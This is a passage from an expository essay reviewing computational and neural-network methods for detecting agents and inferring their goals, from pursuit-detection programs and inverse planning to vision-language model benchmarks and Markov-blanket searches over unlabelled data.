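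In a 1999 chapter, Blythe, Todd and Miller found that several ways of combining the cues matched adults' accuracy. Berretty and colleagues had found that changing the order of the cues altered the accuracy of elimination by only a few percentage points. How the cues are combined therefore seems to matter less than having the right cues.

The elimination procedure is not specific to agents. Berretty and colleagues used it to sort irises by species, wines by vintage and mushrooms by whether they were poisonous, and it was right more than 90% of the time. The program's information about intentions is all in the cues and bins, which the designers chose for a scene with exactly two moving objects.

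The program also has no category for "no agent". Given two leaves blowing across a car park, it would still assign them one of its six intentions. Adding the category would require examples of everything that moves without being an agent. Berretty and colleagues say the program should also take account of how common each category is and how serious each mistake would be. A detector would need to do both, since agents may be very rare among the candidates.

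### Following a possible pursuer's path

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have written a program that can report that nothing is happening. It works directly from video, and Kon, Khemlani and Lovett (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Pursuit Detection in Dynamic Visual Scenes*, describe the first version. A red circle moves around a screen with one or five circles of other colours. The viewer, human or program, decides whether the red circle is chasing one of them and, if so, which one. The program repeats three steps:

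1. It finds the red circle and works out its direction from its recent positions.
2. It moves a small window of attention forwards from the red circle along that direction.
3. If the window meets another circle, it adds one to that circle's count.

If the same circle is repeatedly ahead of the red one while both keep moving, it is probably the target, whereas a circle that is ahead only once may just be in the way. The program reports a chase when any circle's count reaches a threshold, and no chase if time runs out first. It also stops early if nothing has appeared in the window after a few seconds.

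In the 2024 study, the program's average response times correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with those of 98 people. This close fit is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the program's settings after seeing the human data and had only four averages to match (two or six circles, with and without a chase).

In a much stricter follow-up test, *Model Predictions and Implications for Chasing Subtlety*, Kon, Khemlani and colleagues ran the program on 180 videos before collecting any human data. They picked settings that made it fast and accurate, then publicly registered what they expected people to do. In the videos with a chase, the red circle deviated from the direct line to its target by up to 0, 30 or 60 degrees. In the others, it pursued an invisible circle in the same way.

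| Measure | Correlation in Experiment 1 (97 people) | Correlation in Experiment 2 (87 people, no feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deciding whether there was a chase | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Identifying the target | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Several predictions were right. People took longer when there were more circles, and they took longer to recognise a chase when the red circle moved less directly. They rarely missed a chase at 0 or 30 degrees but missed more at 60.

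At 60 degrees, people found a chase easier to detect with two circles on the screen than with six, contrary to one registered prediction based on the program. People were also much quicker than the program to decide correctly that there was no chase, and the researchers conclude that people must use different rules for deciding when to stop looking.

The 0.99 correlation for identifying the target overstates how closely the program matched people. With two circles, only one could be the target, so both people and the program were bound to get half of these conditions right. A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in overall accuracy, and people identified the target more accurately than the program in the hardest condition.

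The program's predictions about particular mistakes are more informative. The researchers picked three videos in which the red circle's pursuit was perfectly direct and the program always went wrong. In one of them, the red circle chased an orange one, but a yellow circle briefly trailed the orange one. The program predicted that people would notice the chase after 5.4 to 6.1 seconds and then choose yellow. Of the people who watched it, 42% chose the wrong circle, the highest rate for any direct chase. The great majority of them chose yellow, after 6.1 seconds on average. The second video had no chase, and 34% of people were fooled, as predicted. Only 18% were fooled by the third, and they disagreed about which circle was the target.

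On this evidence, the program captures a good part of how people search for a target, but not how they decide that there isn't one. It also captures the search only when the possible pursuer is identified from the start, as the red circle always is for both the people and the program. If any of the six circles could be the pursuer, the program would have to repeat its search for each one. A computer could do this easily, but it would create more opportunities for one circle to line up with another by accident, the kind of coincidence that misled people in the second video.

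Searching straight ahead also limits what the program can find. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the wolves that intercepted their prey headed for a place the prey had not yet reached, so the program's search window would often be empty. A wolf waiting in ambush has no direction of travel to follow. The program would probably miss the same strategic pursuers that people miss, so it reproduces the human ability better than it detects pursuit.

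### Working backwards from a plan

Neither program accounts for obstacles. A dot that goes around a wall may spend much of its time heading away from its goal, and a rule based on direction will then give the wrong answer. In the experiments with the jumping ball, infants expected the ball to jump only when something was in its way, so they seem to allow for obstacles.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a program. Planning means starting with a goal and working out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and asks which goal would have made it a sensible plan. It uses Bayes' rule:

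P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely each goal seemed beforehand, and P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. Both depend on the map, since a wall changes which routes are sensible.

To calculate P(actions | goal), the program needs a model of how agents plan. In Baker and colleagues' version, the agent moves on a grid. Each move costs it 1, or √2 if the move is diagonal, and staying still also costs 1, until it reaches its goal. It therefore wants to get there by the shortest route. It doesn't always choose the best move, but it chooses cheaper ones more often:

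P(move | goal) ∝ exp(−β × total cost of reaching the goal if it makes that move)

The number β measures how consistent the agent is. The agent moves at random when β = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as β increases.

A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose a dot on an open grid can move one square north, south, east or west, and β = 1. Goal A is three squares east and three squares north of the starting point, and goal B is three east and three south. If the dot wants to reach A, going north or east keeps the total cost at 6. Going south or west raises it to 8, because the dot will have to undo the move later. Each good move is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as each bad one, which gives probabilities of 44% for north, 44% for east and 6% for each of the others. For B, north and south swap places. If the two goals seem equally likely at first, the program's estimate changes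 as follows:

| Move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Estimated probability that the goal is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| East | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| North | 44% | 6% | 88% |
| North | 44% | 6% | 98% |

The moves east fit both goals equally well, so they don't help the observer tell which goal the dot has. The first move north is strong evidence for A, but its strength depends on what the observer assumes. If β were 0.5, the dot would make more mistakes, and the first move north would raise the estimate for A only to 73%. An observer who initially thought B nine times as likely as A would give A 45% after the first move north and 86% after the second.

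Baker and colleagues compared several versions of this program with human judgements. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens moving towards goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals and, at each pause, rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier. In the third, 23 people saw complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point.

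One version allows a single fixed goal, another lets the goal change on the way, and a third lets the dot visit one other place before its goal. Baker and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move and treats whatever it is heading towards as its goal. The table gives each version's correlation with people's judgements.

| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
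|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop allowed on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version in each experiment matches people's judgements very closely, but in the first experiment the heading rule does almost as well. Most of the difference comes from a few films in which a wall had a gap that was a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even though its latest moves fitted both goals equally well. All the planning versions reproduced this judgement. The heading rule rated A and B about equal because it doesn't use the earlier part of the path. Planning therefore improves on the heading rule mainly when the surroundings make a detour informative about the goal.

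The third experiment shows one practical way to make a program prefer simple goals. Without such a preference, the program could explain too much, because with enough intermediate stops some goal will fit any path, even one that wanders by accident. The program therefore treats a goal with a stop as less likely beforehand. Overcoming this takes evidence such as a large detour or several journeys through the same point from different starting places. People's confidence that there was a stop grew in much the same way.

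Different versions won in different experiments, but in each experiment the winner was also the version that best explained the dots' paths, which Baker and colleagues calculated without using any human judgements. A program could therefore choose the right version by itself.

The correlations measure how closely the program's judgements match people's, so a program that made the same mistakes as people would score well. They show that inverse planning describes human judgement well in simple mazes, but do not measure how often people or the program would correctly identify the goals of real agents.

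Inverse planning also extends beyond a single agent and a fixed target. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) use it to infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The first agent's goal depends on the second's, so an observer has to consider both. Goal inference can take a lot of computing time when there are many possible goals, as a later section explains.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the program the maze layout and the cost and effect of each move. Participants could also see the maze, but had to make their own assumptions about the costs and effects. The program was also built on the assumption that the dot was an agent, and participants were told the same in a story about aliens. Inverse planning in this form therefore infers an agent's goal but doesn't detect the agent. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a higher level that compares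 intentional explanations of a movement with inanimate ones.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a program that checks which of two descriptions better predicts the same behaviour. The first describes it as the behaviour of a "device", which reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules, and the second as that of an "agent", which chooses its actions to achieve a goal. This lets a computer apply Dennett's standard that something is an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour.

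Some things are much easier to describe as devices than as agents with goals, and others are the reverse. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at go" is one short sentence, while a description of the network as a device is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

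If both descriptions seem equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and the square in front of it, which can be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons. This makes 4 × 6 = 24 possible situations, and the program estimates from the triangle's past behaviour how likely each move is in each situation. If the triangle has been in a situation N times before and made a particular move n of those times, the device description gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4).

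An agent, by contrast, has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. It usually makes the best move towards that balloon but sometimes makes a mistake. The program solves the maze for each balloon, then averages over the four goals and all possible rates of mistakes.

These averages keep the agent description from being favoured just because it can fit many different movements. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves and each is the only best move towards the magenta balloon. Averaged over all rates of mistakes, an agent with that goal has a 1/21 probability of making these moves. The goal isn't known in advance, so the program divides this by four, which gives about 1/84. If every move were a random choice among four directions, the probability would be less than one in a trillion.

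The researchers tested the program on a handful of paths. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of a path's probability under one description, so a lower score means a better prediction. A difference of 2.3 means that one description made the path about ten times as likely as the other did.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0 |
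| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 99.9% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 100% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

These verdicts are sensible, and the third and fourth rows show that the program can recognise an inefficient agent. But Orseau and colleagues chose the paths as illustrations, so the table doesn't provide hit and false-alarm rates. They also leave a comparison with human judgements to future work.

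The random path shows a weakness of having only two descriptions. The program gives odds of about twelve to one for "device", but neither description fits the path well. A description that gave each direction a probability of a quarter at every step would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both. A practical detector would need "noise" as a third option.

The verdict also depends heavily on which goals the program considers. For the path that changes direction between balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a version that allows an agent to change its goal. If the goal can't change, the agent score for the same path rises from 30.3 to 92.1, well above the device score of 64.5, and the verdict switches from an almost certain agent to an almost certain device. The program can therefore mistake an agent for a device if the agent's goal is missing from its list, and Zarncke worries most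 about this kind of error.

The choice of devices also matters, because a poor choice can cause a false alarm. Suppose a ball rolls 20 squares in a straight line and happens to end at a balloon. The agent description gives this path a probability of about 1/84, as before. The device description has to learn that the ball keeps going, so the formula above gives the path a probability of at most 1/1,771. The program would therefore put the probability that the ball is an agent at 95% or more. A device description that gave simple rules, such as "keep going", a higher probability from the start would avoid this mistake.

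Orseau and colleagues also consider a more general version, in which every possible computer program counts as a device and shorter programs count as more likely. But one of those programs can work out what an agent would do, so the penalty for calling something a device never exceeds the length of that program, however long the behaviour continues. The researchers suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Everything may then look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time spent planning, so they propose an extra penalty for goals to compensate. There may be no neutral way to set these penalties, and the researchers describe the resulting probability as subjective, since it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

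### Removing the designers' help

These programs give premise 3 limited support. Sorting intentions takes seven measurements and some bins, finding a chase takes a scan and a few counters, and inferring a goal takes a planner with no information about human life. So these tasks don't require a person's broad knowledge once someone has set them up. But the designers used their own knowledge to set them up. They gave most of the programs the objects' positions or movements. The chase program finds the circles in the video by itself, but they specified which one might be the pursuer.

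The program may easily do without some of this help. Suppose Orseau and colleagues' program still had the map and the list of goals, but received a table of 400 unlabelled columns instead of the triangle's position. Any of the table's 159,600 ordered pairs of columns might be the horizontal and vertical position of a single thing. If exactly one pair is an agent's position, each pair should start with a probability of 1 in 159,600 rather than equal odds.

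From that starting point, the straight run to the magenta balloon would raise the probability of an agent to only about 0.6%, instead of 99.9%. The long route to the blue balloon would raise it to 38%, and the path that heads for two balloons in turn would still raise it to almost 100%. The program could make up for the missing labels by using a longer recording, since more purposeful movement usually provides more evidence while the number of pairs stays the same. It would also have to run its calculations on every pair, but there are few enough for a computer to manage.

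The map is harder to replace. If a program doesn't know where the walls are, a sensible detour looks like a mistake, and it can't tell planning from merely heading somewhere. In an unlabelled table, information about the walls might be spread across other columns or missing. The program would have to learn how the world works from the same recording it was searching for the agent.

The list of goals is probably the hardest part to supply for unfamiliar agents. A program can generate its own list for a maze because every goal there is a place. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues allowed any square of a 17 by 8 grid, marked or not, to be a goal or a stop on the way, which gives up to 136 possible destinations. A company or a system of language models may be trying to raise a price, keep a contract or avoid being switched off, and nobody has an equivalent of the grid from which a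 program could list such goals.

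## Neural networks that learn to see agents in video

A neural network trained on video might learn some of what the designers of those programs had to supply, such as which parts of an image form one object, how obstacles limit movement and what an agent is trying to reach. A small network that did this would support premise 3 better than inverse planning does, because nobody would have given it a map or a list of goals. Large general models can also describe agents in pictures, but they have learned about nearly everything else too, so their success is a different kind of evidence.

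### Dividing a picture into slots

Muppidi's Harvard thesis (March 2025) describes a specialised network called Variational Agent Discovery (VAD). It learns from 64-by-64-pixel videos of simple games, with no record of the players' actions or goals.

VAD first has to divide each picture into things. It does so with slot attention, an existing technique that works roughly like this:

1. One part of the network summarises each small patch of the frame as a list of numbers.
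2. A fixed number of "slots", which are also lists of numbers, compete for the patches. Each patch contributes mostly to the slot that matches it best.
3. The slots carry their values over to the next frame, so a slot tends to keep following the same thing.
4. A decoder turns each slot back into a partial picture, then overlays the partial pictures to make a whole frame.

Training adjusts the network until the frames it predicts resemble the real ones. The designer chooses the number of slots (between four and eight in these games) but not what goes into them. An earlier network, SAVi, already does this, and it treats every slot alike.

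### An action for every slot

VAD adds the assumption that agents move because they choose actions, which an observer can infer from the movement. It learns three more things:

- The inverse model compares a slot in two successive frames and estimates which action would explain the change.
- The policy gives the probability of each action before the network has seen the next frame.
- The forward model predicts the slot's next state from the inferred action and the current slots.

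Training then tries to increase this score for each slot:

E[log P(next state | action, current slots)] − KL(inferred actions ‖ policy)

The first term is high when the inferred action helps the forward model predict what happens next. E means an average over the inverse model's distribution of possible actions. The second term is a penalty that grows as the inferred action probabilities diverge from the policy's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Without this penalty, the inverse model could encode the next frame in the action, because it receives that frame as input.

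In an example in the thesis, the inverse model gives "right" a probability of 70%, while the policy had given it 50%. With the thesis's figures for the other four actions, the penalty is about 0.15. If the inverse model had instead given 70% to "left", to which the policy had given only 15%, and 5% to "right", the penalty would have been about 0.93. The penalty therefore favours explanations in which each thing behaves as it usually does. Muppidi adds up the scores of all the slots and combines them with a measure of how well the predicted frame matches the real one.

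This objective does not separate agents from other things. A wall is easy to predict whatever action the network assigns to it, so it gets an excellent score. A leaf in a gusty wind is hard to predict from the current frame, but the inferred "actions" could encode the effects of the gusts. An agent should differ from a leaf in that its actions suit its circumstances. The mathematics in the thesis allows for this by making the policy depend on the slot's state, but in the network Muppidi built, the policy is one learned list of probabilities that stays the same whatever the slot contains. It can record that a player often goes right, but not that the player goes right when the goal is on the right.

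### Three games and a missing obstacle

Muppidi tested VAD on three games. In the first, a triangle finds its way around a small grid to a green box. In the second, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare onions. In the third, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each test changed something that had stayed the same in training.

To find out what the slots contained, Muppidi trained simple classifiers to read the agent's action from them and compared VAD with SAVi.

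| Game | What was new in the test | Guessing | SAVi, familiar and new | VAD, familiar and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | The goal was a red key | 25% | 80%, 46% | 93%, 79% |
| Kitchen, first cook | The layout was upside down | 20% | 69%, 50% | 81%, 72% |
| Kitchen, second cook | The layout was upside down | 20% | 68%, 48% | 80%, 70% |
| Landmarks | A third agent joined two familiar ones | 20% | 65%, 48% | 82%, 76% |

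VAD's largest advantage over SAVi in a new situation is 33 percentage points, in the grid game. The gap there was similar when classifiers were used to identify the agent's goal from the slots. When the goal was new, they scored 83% with VAD and 51% with SAVi. Since both networks use slots, VAD's gains presumably come from modelling actions.

Another test copied the infant experiment with the jumping ball. VAD learned from videos in which a red ball jumped over an obstacle to reach a green box. Muppidi then removed the obstacle, and the network predicted that the ball would go straight to the box, although it had never seen the ball do so. The evidence is limited to three predicted frames, with no error rate. The infant study had a control group that had watched the ball make pointless jumps. An equivalent control would be useful here, because a network that had only learned to draw the ball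 getting closer to the box might also pass the test. The policy is the same wherever the ball is, so it can't explain the straight path, and the forward model is the more likely source.

### Which slot holds the agent

VAD does not identify which of its slots represent agents. To measure accuracy, Muppidi trained classifiers on the true actions and goals, ranked the slots by how well their contents predicted them, and reported results for the best slots. In a separate analysis of three agents, Muppidi matched slots to agents by looking at the reconstructed pictures. The network therefore learns without labels, but identifying the agent slots afterwards requires either labels or human inspection. The goal classifier in the grid game also chose from four possible goals, which someone had to supply.

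Choosing the best slot afterwards can inflate a score. If four slots each made an independent guess among four actions, at least one would be right 68% of the time. The comparison with guessing may therefore be unfair, but the comparison between the two networks is fair because SAVi had the same advantage.

The slots also don't always follow an agent's boundary. In the kitchen game, one slot reconstructed the red cook together with the onions, and another reconstructed the blue cook with the cooking pot and its progress bar. Muppidi sees this as a sensible grouping by behaviour. It is also an example of Bohr's problem of the stick, because a cook and a pot might or might not be one agent, and the network has no rule for deciding.

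The games were also an easy test because little moved except the agents and the things they handled, and the third agent in the landmark game was a circle like the other two. A network that treated "red and moving" as the sign of an agent would have done well. The agents also followed optimal policies and had at most five actions to choose from. Gao, Newman and Scholl's identical discs, most of which move without chasing anything, would be a much harder test. VAD shows that a small network can learn a good deal about how agents behave without general knowledge. This gives some support to premise 3, but VAD's false-alarm rate is unknown.

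### The value of one supplied concept

Learning everything from examples can be inefficient when a single concept would solve most of the task. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained two versions of a network on short sequences of icons. In each sequence, an actor went to one of two objects, and the objects then swapped places. Animate actors, such as a girl, went to the same object again, while inanimate ones, such as a suitcase, went to the same place. The network had to predict which way the actor would go.

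One version received the label "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor, and the other had to work out the difference from the actors' behaviour. With 320 training examples, the version with labels scored 100% and the version without them about 80%. On actors that neither had seen before, they scored 100% and 65% respectively.

The label is a large hint, because it determines which of two rules applies in this artificial world. But in a further experiment, Treger and Ullman had the first version learn the concept from movement. An actor counted as animate if it changed position between the first two frames. After training on 320 labelled examples, the network classified actors perfectly and could then solve the main task. The version that learned everything at once scored 60%, and this rose to 85% with the largest training set. A designer may therefore gain more by supplying one good cue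 for agency than by adding a lot of data, if the cue works in the new setting.

### General models on dots and triangles

Large multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, did badly on point-light displays when Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The test used ActPLD, a set of clips in which dots mark the joints of moving people. On the 158 clips of a single person, sweeping a floor or dancing, for example, the models averaged between 34% and 41% correct. People scored 93%, and guessing among the three options would give 33%.

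Half of each model's average came from a different task, in which another model judged whether a free description matched the action, so 33% isn't the right baseline for the average. On the three-option questions alone, scores ranged from 29% to 46%.

The comparison with people is weak because it used only two raters. The models also saw only eight consecutive frames of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, in which a person sweeping a floor hardly moves. Every clip contained a person, so the test measured whether models could name an action, not whether they could detect an agent.

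Newer models did better on a related task, though with similar restrictions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to describe 12 animations of two triangles. In four, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other; in four, one chases or follows the other; and in four, the triangles drift independently. Other language models rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5.

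The average was 0.92 for drifting, 1.97 for chasing and following, and 2.31 for the subtler interactions. The models described pursuit quite differently from drifting, and on the chasing clips their overall ratings were close to those of typical adults. They scored well below adults on the subtler clips, where adults average 4.3. But the models saw each 20-second clip as 16 stills in a single image, one every 1.25 seconds. Numbering the stills helped some models, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out the order of events.

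A correct description is also hard to define. Yun and Lu (2025), in *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, showed 114 students 27 animations made by people acting out words such as "flirt" and "herd" with two triangles. Most animations drew several different labels from the students. GPT-4o used a narrower range of labels, and neither it nor the students reliably identified the words the animators had acted out. Barrett and colleagues' observers did much better with six interactions, so a low score with 27 may be due as much to the labels as to the observer.

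### Woodward's toys, with girls and balls

Treger and Ullman also gave general models a version of Woodward's infant task with the hand and two toys. In their videos, a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects, or a pendulum knocks a ball towards one. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks the more likely continuation from two images. In the correct one, the girl or dog moves to the same object as before, while the ball moves to the same place. They tested 200 adults, who each saw one video, and eight models, some of them added in a 2026 revision.

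The raw scores mix discrimination with bias, so the table also gives d′, which measures discrimination alone. A hit means predicting that an animate actor will follow its object, and a false alarm means predicting the same of an inanimate actor.

| Viewer | Correct, animate | Correct, inanimate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 1.6 |
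| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −0.3 |

In each of the four model families, one model distinguished animate from inanimate actors and an older or smaller one did not. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 discriminated about equally well. Claude did much worse on the animate videos because it mostly predicted that actors would repeat their paths, while GPT-5.2 leaned towards predicting that they would follow objects. With 100 videos of each kind, the values of d′, which measures discrimination, are approximate.

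This test measures whether a model can infer what follows from being animate more than whether it can detect animacy. A model that recognises a picture of a dog has already learned to associate dogs with having preferences, so it doesn't need to use any information about how the dog moves.

### Films and conversations

General models do best on scenes with many recognisable people. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 film stills of complicated social behaviour. For each still, they collected 20 human descriptions and had other people choose the best as the standard. The four older models' descriptions were further from that standard than the worst human descriptions. The five newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the best human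 descriptions. They did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so memorisation of famous films doesn't fully explain the result.

Vision-language models can still fail to understand what they see in a video. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) paired 200 main questions with simpler ones that checked whether a model could see what it needed to answer them. Six of the seven models tested got 70% to 86% of the simpler questions right, but scored 32 to 51 percentage points lower on the main ones.

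A model can also match people's overall accuracy while differing from them in its errors and in the information it uses. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models and panels of about 90 people on whether two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other. With sound and picture, the majority vote of the human panel was right for 72% of the pairs and the best model for 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the model classified 92% of the strangers correctly and only 42% of the acquainted pairs, while the human panel was about equally good at both. Adding the picture to the sound raised the panel's score from 64% to 72% but did not improve the best model's.

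### A second existence proof

A general model that recognises a chase is a second existence proof, after the brain, and in one respect a better one, because it is already a program. Nobody has to argue from biology that a machine could do the job. Researchers can also copy the model, run it on a million test cases and examine its internal workings, which they cannot do with a person.

A network also needn't see as people do to identify agents. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, points out that identical answers can come from very different ways of organising a picture. This doesn't undermine an existence proof, which only needs the answers to be right, but it does make success on the displays people find easy a poor guide to where a model will fail.

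The model is much weaker evidence for premise 3, because it has learned from a large part of what people have written and photographed. Treger and Ullman mention training sets of 15 trillion pieces of text and nearly six billion captioned images. The model may contain a compact mechanism for spotting agents, or the skill may be spread across everything it has learned about people and animals.

The available comparisons between models don't settle whether these skills are separate or depend on a shared general ability. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* found that models that did well on one of six kinds of question tended to do well on the others. This could reflect a shared ability, but larger and better-trained models would probably improve at everything even if the skills were separate. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, Gemini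 3.0 Pro, was right every time on a task that required acting on what another viewer could see, while most of the others failed it completely. Yet Gemini, like all the other models, fell short of typical adults on the subtler triangle clips. Such differences show that the two tasks require different things, but not whether either skill could work without the rest of the model.

A more direct test would be to have the general model label many thousands of moving displays, train a small network on those labels, and measure how well the small network identifies agents in new displays. If it did nearly as well as the general model, the skill would be separable in the sense that premise 3 requires.

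Premise 4 is harder to support with either kind of network. Film stills, dogs and even wandering triangles are familiar subjects, and a general model may have read descriptions of the classic animations. Each frame VAD receives is in effect a table row with 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 columns, far more than the 400 in the earlier example. But VAD's first stage, like the spider's eye, relies on information about which points in the picture are neighbours, and shuffling the columns would destroy that information.

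A general model could at least attempt the shuffled table, since it can write and run programs. If it found the agents that way, the program it wrote might be the specialised algorithm Zarncke is looking for.

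## Algorithms that search unlabelled variables for agents

Shuffling the columns of a table destroys any picture it contained but leaves the statistical relations between the columns unchanged. A program that relies only on those relations can therefore search the shuffled table. Zarncke's program looks for groups of columns with a statistical boundary around them. It has no general knowledge of people, animals or jobs, so if it found agents reliably, its success would establish premise 3 without relying on the human example. It can't yet find them reliably, partly because a statistical boundary can also surround things that are not agents. A more exact test for agents exists, but it requires experiments on variables that someone has already chosen.

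### The boundary of a thermostat

Suppose that someone records four quantities from a heated room:

- the reading of a temperature sensor
- an internal setting, which changes to "heat" when the reading falls below 19° and to "rest" when it rises above 21°, and otherwise stays as it was
- whether the heater is on
- the temperature of the room

The room affects the setting only through the sensor, and the setting affects the room only through the heater. The room and the setting are still correlated, since the setting is usually "heat" when the room is cold. But given the sensor's reading and the present setting, knowing the room's true temperature wouldn't help predict the next setting.

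The sensor and the heater form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 to simplify calculations with many uncertain quantities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows about all four can ignore everything else, including phone calls from neighbours who heard the alarm, when estimating whether anything moved.

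Work on agents divides the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. The remaining variables are internal or external. Zarncke's condition for a boundary is

P(inside next, outside next | now) = P(inside next | now) × P(outside next | now),

where "now" means the present values of the internal, sensory and active variables. For example, suppose that these values give the setting a 10% chance of switching in the next minute and the room a 30% chance of cooling by half a degree. If the condition holds, both will happen 3% of the time.

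Real boundaries are rarely this tight. Heat might seep through the thermostat's casing and affect its circuit directly, bypassing the sensor. Zarncke therefore accepts a boundary if the leak is no larger than a small number ε:

information shared by (inside next, outside next), given now ≤ ε.

The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another once we know a third set of variables. Suppose that, given everything known now, the setting and the room each have an even chance of changing. With no leak, half the time they would either both change or both stay the same. If this happened 55% of the time, the leak would be about 0.007 bits, and at 60% it would be about 0.029 bits. A program with ε = 0.01 would accept the boundary in the 55% case and reject it in the 60% case.

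Zarncke also argues that boundaries have to leak, because otherwise an agent couldn't learn from its surroundings. This seems mistaken, since a sensor can bring information in without violating the condition. But his practical reason for allowing a leak is sound, because a program that required zero leakage would reject almost everything in real data.

### Zarncke's search

The program takes a table and proceeds as follows:

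1. It filters the columns, keeping those that are active during the recording.
2. It measures how much information the columns share and groups them into N clusters, so that columns sharing a lot of information end up together.
3. It tests whether each cluster has a boundary that leaks no more than ε.
4. If the tests fail, it reduces N, which makes the clusters larger, and returns to step 2.
5. It classifies the columns of each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and all other columns as external.

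Step 4 is there because using too many clusters can split an agent. If the thermostat's setting is in one cluster and its heater is in another, the clusters influence each other directly and will probably fail the test. With a smaller N, the setting and the heater may end up in the same cluster.

Clustering avoids testing every possible group of columns, but it can overlook a group. Suppose an agent stores a random key and compares it with each sensor reading, then outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If readings and keys are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, no two of the reading, key and output columns share any information, although any two determine the third. Comparing columns in pairs therefore gives no basis for grouping these three.

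Zarncke tested the program on data from his own simulation of simple controllers sharing an environment, so he knew which columns belonged to which controller. He reports three main difficulties.

The first is that the program quickly merges agents that interact or share resources. A strict boundary requires agents to be independent, and these aren't. Zarncke thinks an agent's useful boundary is where it can respond effectively to its inputs, even if that boundary isn't perfectly tight. The merging is a serious problem for the comparison with people. A wolf and a sheep that flees from it affect each other constantly, so the program might well report a single agent in a display where people easily see two.

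The program also merges agents that behave identically. For example, it reports several solar panels in different places as one agent because they all respond to sunlight in the same way. This contradicts the simulation's record, but Zarncke came to think the merging made sense. It is also defensible by Dennett's standard of successful prediction, since one description predicts all the panels equally well. People would count the panels separately because they can see them in separate places, but unlabelled columns don't show which values are positions.

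Finally, the program misclassifies variables that rarely change, unless the recording is very long. For example, a smoke alarm that stays silent throughout the recording gives no evidence of what it responds to. Zarncke rewrote his simulated controllers to change state more often, so his data were partly adapted to the method. He recommends that a practical program flag variables that rarely change instead of classifying them.

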